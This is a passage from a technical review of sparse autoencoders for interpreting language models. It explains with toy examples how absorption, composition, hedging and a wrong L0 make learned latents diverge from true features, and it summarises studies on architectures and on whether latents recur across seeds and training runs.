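Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. This simplification assumes that every latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space.

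If a feature is either present or absent, a second latent for it does not lower the loss. If all features are like this, the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most common. For a manifold, each additional latent can lower the loss a little further, as the fifth latent did for the point at 45°. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a plain circle, the loss could take dozens of latents to level off. Adding another latent to a common manifold may therefore lower the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

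How many more features a larger autoencoder finds depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank and how quickly the loss on a feature falls as it gets more latents. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, which are among Michaud and colleagues' rough estimates, the exponent is 0.7. An autoencoder with ten times as many latents would then find only about five times as many features.

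In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold. A simulated SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Every other feature needed only one latent, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real SAEs, but they give good reason to think it may not. In the toy manifolds that took many latents, all points were equally far from the centre, as if the feature always had the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Extensive tiling should also produce many latents with almost identical decoder columns, but they did not find a large share of such latents in SAEs from Gemma Scope. Even at two latents per dimension, a feature that spans a plane would take four latents, so the number of latents would still differ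 from the number of features.

### Recovering known directions

Even if every feature has one direction, training still has to find it. Whether it does is hard to check in a real model, because nobody knows the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in which each feature has one direction by construction. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and made each activation vector by multiplying about 20 of them by random positive strengths and adding the results.

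In one version of the data, every direction had a 1 in 160 chance of being present. In the other, the chances ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, which is closer to how unevenly latents fire in practice. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on both versions: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested SAEs of increasing size together. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct target L0, 20. Researchers would not know these values for a real model.

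They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average vector. To measure recovery, they took each true direction and found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity to it.

| SAE | Explained variance, equal frequencies | Directions recovered, equal frequencies | Explained variance, unequal frequencies | Directions recovered, unequal frequencies |
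|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | not stated in the text | 99.9% | 0.71 | 43% |
| BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 | 0.71 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | about 0.67 | almost none | 0.71 | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none | 0.71 | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK reconstructed about two thirds of the variance, yet only three true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder column. A rough calculation shows why incorrect directions can be useful when the space is this crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. If 20 directions are present at strength 1, the sum of their overlaps with an absent direction has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent directions will therefore seem to be present at strength 1 or more, which is twice the number actually present.

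When some directions occurred more often than others, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. An SAE can reconstruct such data well while missing nine directions in ten, because the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all occurrences. If a model represents deception along a direction that is active on one token in 100,000, an SAE's high explained variance is little reason to think that the SAE has found that direction.

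TopK's 99.9% shows that the data contained enough information to identify the directions and that an SAE with an ordinary encoder could find them, though the other three designs failed to. So the third premise can be true for one SAE and false for another trained on the same data. When frequencies were unequal, TopK recovered about five times as many directions as the other designs, but explained variance did not distinguish it from them.

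Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. One could also have expected BatchTopK to do better, because the number of directions present varied from vector to vector, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to this variation.

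The artificial directions also occurred independently of one another, which is unlikely in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), in which the directions' occurrences are correlated. TopK again did better. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 100 had almost the same explained variance, 0.897 and 0.891. But the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest decoder column was 0.644 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK.

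Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage extends to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with some weights frozen at random values scored close to fully trained ones on standard tests. They conclude that the near-perfect recovery was an artefact of the simplified data. The comparison does not establish this, because it shows that the tests are weak but does not measure how many of the model's directions TopK recovers.

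The recovery rates are also poor estimates for real SAEs. The artificial vectors had 100 entries, while Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304, and nobody knows how many directions a real model uses or how often each occurs. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while recovering almost none of the underlying directions, but it does not show that this usually happens.

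Even an SAE with the right directions may not fire the right latents. Suppose the decoder columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (1.6, 0.8). Latents 1 and 3, both at strength 1, reconstruct the input exactly. Latents 1 and 2, at strengths 1.6 and 0.8, also reconstruct it exactly. Both solutions use two latents, so a limit of two active latents does not favour either. Latent 3, which might be labelled "deception", fires only in the first solution.

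*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable for some sets of decoder columns, because for any encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but makes different latents fire on some inputs. It also proves that the ambiguity nearly disappears if, for any two inputs, the latents that fire on either one have nearly perpendicular columns, and the latents occur in varied enough combinations. In the example, the third column is far from perpendicular to the other two. Nelson and colleagues report that trained SAEs approximately meet the perpendicularity condition, so the problem may be milder in practice than in the worst case.

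### Latents that fire on many tokens

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a latent that tracks something in the model. SAEs contain some dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on as many as half. If activations are sums of rare features, these latents look like a fault in training. They are also hard to interpret from the passages they fire on, and some researchers have added penalties to the loss to remove them.

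Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training or reflect structure in the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

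The SAE trained without the dense part learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If dense latents were only a by-product of training, new ones should have appeared in the first SAE as well as in the control. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and decoder columns. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both positive and negative values along one direction in the model.

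Sun and colleagues then found that some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. This distance is relevant at every token, so we have no reason to expect the model to represent it rarely. Other dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. Ablating one latent at layer 25 changed the model's certainty about the next token far more than ablating randomly chosen latents did, which is evidence that the model uses that latent's direction.

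One group of dense latents seems to track whatever a text is currently about. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino and the opposite latent fired on the search for a buyer, while in another text the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified such latents and asked a language model which latent's passages the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in at most about 5% of cases for the most successful pairs when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% of cases when they came from other texts. A fixed label such as "casino" would therefore be wrong for these latents, even though they appear to influence what the model writes.

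Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are noisy combinations of rarer features. The retraining test cannot rule this out for any particular latent, because it removes the whole subspace the dense latents span. Two latents could span the same plane as two of the model's signals even if each latent mixes both signals. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility for latents that track the distance from the last full stop and from the last line break, which are hard to tell apart.

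## How the sparsity objective makes latents differ from features

Inferring real features from a trained SAE also assumes that the features' directions give the lowest loss. This can be false even if every feature has exactly one direction, few features occur at a time, and training finds the best solution. Because training penalises or limits firings, a set of latents that reconstructs the same activations with fewer firings does better, whether or not those latents match the features.

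### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed this with a toy dataset of four features, whose directions are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature has strength 1 when present. Feature 0 occurs in 25% of inputs, and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and a small L1 penalty recovered all four directions.

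Chanin and colleagues then changed the data so that feature 1 still occurred in 5% of inputs, but only together with feature 0. Many real features are related this way. For example, a token that is the word "short" also starts with S. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child.

Let d₀ and d₁ be the directions of the parent and the child. The faithful solution has one latent for each direction, and both latents fire when both features are present. In the alternative solution, latent 0 keeps d₀ as its decoder column, but its encoder row becomes d₀ − d₁. The input d₀ still gives 1, while d₀ + d₁ gives 1 − 1 = 0. Latent 1 detects d₁, but its decoder column points along d₀ + d₁, so this latent alone can reconstruct the pair. If the column has length 1, the latent must fire at strength √2 to do so.

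| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful: latent 0, latent 1 | Absorbing: latent 0, latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₀ | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| d₀ + d₁ | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |
| neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly. The faithful solution has 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents active on average, and the absorbing one has 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The L1 penalty also falls from 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05√2, or about 0.27. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on these data learned the absorbing pattern for features 0 and 1, and still represented the two independent features correctly.

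In the absorbing solution, latent 0 has perfect precision for feature 0 but only 80% recall, because it misses the 5% of inputs that also contain feature 1. A researcher who reads the passages where it fires will find no mistakes, because its only errors are failures to fire. Latent 1 has perfect precision and recall for feature 1, but its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two feature directions. Ablating latent 1 would therefore remove both "short" and "starts with S" from the reconstruction.

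Latent 0 has the right decoder column but the wrong firing pattern, and latent 1 has the reverse problem, so neither matches a feature. Latent 1 would match its feature if we took d₀ + d₁ as the proper representation of "short", on the grounds that being the word "short" includes starting with S. Latent 0 would still miss a fifth of the occurrences of "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They consider a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1):

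encoder rows: d₀ − δd₁ and d₁

decoder columns: d₀ and d₁ + δd₀

On the input d₀ + d₁, the latents fire at 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)d₀ + d₁ + δd₀ = d₀ + d₁, which is exact for every δ. The L1 penalty is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the child feature's frequency.

The proof covers only this family, so it shows that the faithful solution is not optimal, but it doesn't show that full absorption is optimal. It also allows the second decoder column to be longer than 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty at full absorption to 0.25. If the columns must have length 1, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)). This also steadily decreases from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds.

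Absorption can also occur in an SAE without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input on data with twelve features. Ten occurred independently, each in 15% of inputs. A parent feature occurred in 40% of inputs, and its child in 60% of those. A faithful SAE would need an average of 1.5 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 active latents per input, which exceeds the limit of two. The SAE learned absorption instead, which reduces the average for the parent and child together to 0.40 and the total to 1.90.

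Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied, latent 1 could not reconstruct both features alone, because its decoder column fixes the ratio of d₀ to d₁, so latent 0 made up the difference. Latent 0 fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had strength 1, and it did not fire when feature 0 fell to 0.75. These values fit the formulas above with δ at about 0.78. Partial absorption also appeared when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, so the child feature does not always have to occur with the parent. Chanin and colleagues also report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

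### Composition

In composition, one latent stands for a combination of features, and neither feature has to imply the other. Suppose every input shows a circle, a square or a triangle in red, green or blue, and all nine combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the six features have perpendicular directions, each feature has strength 1 when present, and the SAE has no decoder bias. The SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine latents, one for each combination.

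| Solution | Latents needed | Active per input | L1 cost per input | Squared error if only one latent may fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour or shape | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | √2, about 1.41 | 0 |

An ordinary encoder can detect the combinations. If a latent's encoder row is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square" and its bias is −1, its activation is 2 − 1 = 1 on a blue square and 0 on a blue circle or a red square. Multiplying the row and the bias by √2 gives the activation needed for a decoder column of length 1.

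With composition, fewer latents fire on each input, but the SAE needs more latents in total. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, and 100 if each combination does. Adding ten sizes raises these totals to 30 and 1,000. Making an SAE larger can therefore encourage composition, because more latents are available for common combinations. The SAE with four latents recovered four independent features because it had no latents left for combinations.

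Composition lowers the sparsity penalty in the example even though colour and shape are independent, so the features do not have to be correlated. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe composition as a result of two factors often occurring together, which is right if it means that the combination is common.

The "blue square" latent has perfect precision for "blue", but a recall of only one third. It may still match "blue square", which is also a property of the input. We can't tell from the latent whether the model has a separate direction for blue squares or just adds its directions for "blue" and "square". The difference would appear on new combinations. If the training data contained no blue triangles, an SAE with one latent per combination would have eight latents, and none of them would fire on a blue triangle,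 so the squared error would be 2. An SAE with one latent for each colour and one for each shape would reconstruct the same input perfectly.

### Too few latents

Absorption and composition both require enough latents to represent the more specific features or combinations. An SAE with fewer latents than features has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Its latents mix in parts of features that have no latent of their own, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

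In the earlier example, the parent and child have frequencies of 25% and 5%. If the SAE has only one latent, with direction d₀, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses d₁ whenever the child is present, so the average squared error is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Turning the direction about 13° towards d₁ adds an error of 0.053 on the 20% of inputs with the parent alone, but reduces the error from 1 to 0.55 on the 5% with both. The average error falls to about 0.038, the lowest that a single direction can achieve without biases.

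This direction contains about a quarter as much of d₁ as of d₀, which agrees with what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained such an SAE. Its latent still fires exactly when the parent is present, so its precision and recall for the parent are perfect and do not reveal the mixture. In absorption, by contrast, the parent latent has the correct decoder column but imperfect recall.

Hedging can also occur between features that are not parent and child. If two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. When the two features were independent, the latent learned only the more common one, and the decoder bias took on the other. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features had a mild positive correlation.

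With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. But if the features are a parent and a child, a second latent makes absorption possible, so widening an SAE can replace hedging with absorption, and narrowing it can do the reverse.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. For comparison, they continued training the original SAEs on the same text. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. They measured how far the old columns changed along the new latents' directions and subtracted the result for random directions.

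The changes were much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but they did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. In one case, an added latent fired on links to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost most of the new direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use for such links. Hedging should occur when a general feature and a specific feature are related in this way.

Random directions are a weak control, however, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both old and new latents are likely to follow the high-variance directions. Some of the measured change may therefore reflect ordinary adjustment to the new latents. The trend with width is better evidence for hedging than the measure staying above zero.

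### The wrong number of active latents

Even with enough latents, an SAE may allow too few to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this on toy data with 50 perpendicular features, whose occurrences are correlated and of which 11 are present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with 50 latents learned every feature when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

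The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true directions, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct at the same L0, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the SAE built from the true directions.

The reason is similar to the one for hedging. If the limit stops a latent from firing, its feature is missing from the reconstruction unless another latent carries part of it. A smaller experiment used five features, of which two were present on average, and an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. The SAE started from the correct solution, but training moved it away from that solution. Its latents gained positive components of positively correlated features and negative components of negatively correlated ones.

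A proof in *Sparse but Wrong* covers two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire on each input. For example, the first feature might occur alone in 40% of inputs and with the second in another 40%, with neither in the rest. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. The proof keeps the second latent fixed and turns the first towards the second feature. The error is lowest, at about 0.15, when the first latent is 32° from the first feature.

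In this example, changing the other latent can lower the error further. If the first latent keeps its feature's direction and the second points along the sum of the two features' directions, the right latent fires on every input and the error is zero. This is the absorbing solution again, and here it has the lowest error even without a sparsity penalty.

*Sparse but Wrong* also proposes a way to detect a wrong L0 without knowing the features. Mixtures tend to share components, so the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns should be higher when the latents are mixtures. In the toy data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, probes that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and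 the paper concludes that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

This is reasonable evidence against very low L0 values, but not for one correct L0. The similarity curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption found the best latents for first letters at an L0 of about 25 to 100, varying by letter. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that an L0 could also be too low for some latents and too high for others. The right L0 is also not enough by itself. On Korznikov and colleagues' more crowded data, BatchTopK had the right L0 and still recovered almost none of the directions.

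### Features that always occur together

If two features always occur together at the same strength, no choice of width or L0 will separate them. Let their directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the activations contain only multiples of (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct these activations with the two true directions, with (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), or with (1, 1) alone. The reconstruction error is zero in each case, so it doesn't favour the true directions. The sparsity objective favours the single latent, which has an L0 of 1 instead of 2.

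If the strengths of the two features varied separately, the activations would spread over a plane, and one latent would no longer be enough to reconstruct them. If they varied only together, we would need other inputs to separate the features, as with sentiment and topic, or evidence that later layers use the two directions differently.

### Architectures meant to reduce these effects

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. Their loss adds up the losses of several nested SAEs, each made of the first m latents:

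loss = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. Suppose the smallest SAE contains only the latent for "starts with S". If this latent doesn't fire on "short", this SAE misses both directions on 5% of inputs, for an average error of 0.10. If it fires, the error is 0.05. With λ as small as in the absorption experiment (0.00003), this difference is far larger than any reduction in the sparsity penalty from absorption.

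But the small SAE now has one latent for two features, as in the hedging example. It can reduce its error from 0.05 to 0.038 by mixing some of the direction for "short" into that latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging.

They propose giving the smaller SAEs less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so the right weight could make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three. The best weight left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

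Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of 32,768 latents at five nested sizes, training ten for each setting. They gave each size about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, on probing with a few latents, and on a test of whether ablating latents affects only one concept. SAEs with a higher weight did better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could not fully explain the discrepancy.

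According to Martin-Linares and Ling, ordinary Matryoshka SAEs show much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, and their reconstruction is competitive. However, they take more computation because they reconstruct each input several times, and some of their latents are still redundant or composed.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in a tree and allows a child latent to fire only when its parent fires. In the example, the latent for "short" could not fire unless its parent, "starts with S", also fired, so full absorption between the two would be impossible. If a child latent stops firing, training can assign it to another parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss also rewards the upper levels of the tree for reconstructing the input without the lower ones.

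This extra term is useful because two latents can fire together without being related in meaning. In one tree, a latent for words about time, such as "today", also fired weakly on political words. A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only where the time latent did, so a test based only on firing would count it as a child of the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' decoder columns to align with the direction of a probe trained to detect where the child fires.

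They compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80:

| SAE | Absorption and splitting | Composition | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | baseline | baseline | worse than Tree |
| Matryoshka | better than TopK | much less than TopK | worse than Tree |
| Tree | similar to Matryoshka | slightly more than Matryoshka | better than TopK and Matryoshka |
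| Matching Pursuit | worse than TopK | more than TopK | best |

The Matching Pursuit SAE, which also aims to learn hierarchies, had the best reconstruction and the worst results for absorption, splitting and composition.

Tree SAEs also produced far more pairs that met both of Cao and colleagues' conditions for a parent and child. This result is less independent as evidence, because the architecture and loss were designed around those conditions. The main drawback is a high number of dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure. Some pairs in the tree still fail the alignment test. A child can also fire when its parent fires only faintly, so requiring the parent to fire does not by itself rule out partial absorption.

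Martin-Linares and Ling instead use the language model's predictions to decide which latents to keep. They train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in its smallest level affects the model's next-token loss. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, then train a new SAE that starts with those latents' encoder rows. After seven rounds of this on Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 65,000 latents, 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around these 197 improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures.

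Selecting latents this way adds information about which directions matter to the model's output, which sparsity and reconstruction do not provide. It does not ensure that each latent stands for one feature. The absorbing latent for "short" carries two features that the model may use, and it could score highly because it carries both. The survival of the 197 latents is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because their encoder rows stayed frozen from one round to the next.

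## Whether different autoencoders learn the same latents

Martin-Linares and Ling froze the encoder rows of their 197 latents, so the survival of those latents doesn't show that an SAE trained from scratch would learn them again. To test whether latents recur, researchers train several SAEs on the same model and compare their latents. The model doesn't change between runs, so if one SAE has a "deception" latent and another has nothing like it, the difference must come from the SAEs.

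Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, the building blocks of a model's computation. A set of these units would be unique (there is only one), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Retraining an SAE with a different random seed tests uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, and atomicity by breaking latents into parts.

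### Moving latents between sizes

Bricken and colleagues had already seen latents split as SAEs grew. One latent in a small SAE fired on base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. If splitting were the only effect of size, the latents of a small SAE would respond to the same things as those of a large one, only less specifically.

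Leask and colleagues tested this on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. In a procedure they call stitching, they added a latent's contribution from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE was already reconstructing the same thing, and they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, an SAE that correctly reconstructs a direction at strength 2 would now reconstruct it at strength 4. They therefore swapped reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

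Trying every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by decoder direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. Compared with the smallest SAE, the SAE with 1,536 latents has 657 novel latents, such as the one for "make sure", and 879 reconstruction latents. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they lowered the threshold to 0.4 after looking at the data, so a given cosine similarity doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

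They could turn the SAE with 768 latents step by step into one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Larger SAEs therefore contain new information as well as finer versions of old latents, and the smaller SAEs are incomplete. The largest one is probably incomplete too, since the error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14. But a lower error does not show that a novel latent matches a feature, because an extra latent on a curved manifold would also lower the error.

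### Breaking a latent into parts

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents of the smaller SAE. Composition explains this and splitting doesn't, because a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues looked for the parts of composed latents with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE.

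One of those columns belongs to a latent for Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE broke that column into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby also had a part for words starting with R. Absorption would produce such first-letter parts.

GPT-4o-mini could often identify a latent from descriptions of the parts in its decomposition. Leask and colleagues asked it to choose among five latents, and it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. So a large SAE's latents seem to be at least partly combinations of a small SAE's latents.

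This is good evidence that the decoder columns share components, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the columns, and the rest could include something specific to him. GPT-2 might also represent Einstein with his own direction, which points partly towards "scientist" and "German" because later layers use both facts. A meta-SAE could then find those parts even if the model always handled Einstein as a single unit. To tell these cases apart, one would have to test whether the model uses the parts separately.

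### Training again with a new seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000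 latents, the share was 30%.

One possible explanation is that the model has more features than an SAE has latents, and each run learns a different selection of them. Two SAEs could then share few latents even if every latent matched a feature. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and their results make the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. If every latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight other runs. In fact, about 35% were missing. Some latents must recur far more reliably than others, and if the rest come from a common pool of features, that pool must be very large.

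In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs, but relatively few latents were near this average. Many recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

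The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% partly because the test ignores the encoder, which makes it easier. The SAEs were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs get more latents. They found that overlap also falls as more latents fire per input, rises with longer training, and is higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared across seeds, which made the choice of seed seem unimportant.

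Many unshared latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent and scored how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored high. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on characters inside longer words, so a researcher who had trained only that SAE would not have found the citation latent.

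The unstable latents differ from the stable ones as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Unstable latents also fired less than half as often as stable ones. To compensate for this difference in frequency, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

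However, the unstable latents from different runs span similar subspaces, even though few of the individual directions agree, so they are not just noise. For example, in a plane, three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct any point, and so can three latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. No latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 to any latent in the other, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If the points are spread evenly around the plane, the data give no reason to prefer either set.

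Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the subspace containing the true directions but not the directions themselves. The evidence from GPT-2 is less decisive because the unstable latents effectively occupied 59–65% of the activation space's dimensions and the stable ones about 80%, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably.

### More data, and one more adjective

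Seeds are not the only source of variation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found:

| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Shared |
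|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference SAE's, but the BatchTopK SAE shared only a sixth of its latents with the reference SAE. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't mean that the latents have settled.

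Having the same partner by both measures is weak evidence of similarity. In one such pair, the latent from the smaller run fires on medical words and its partner fires on mathematical expressions and code. The agreement may also come partly from the starting weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index number (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about *Gemma Scope*, because they learned from DeepMind that all of its SAEs started from one seed. Some similarities between those SAEs may disappear with independent seeds.

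More data might not be enough to make SAEs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same latents, but they have to assume that all SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same latents. That assumption is false for the evenly filled plane.

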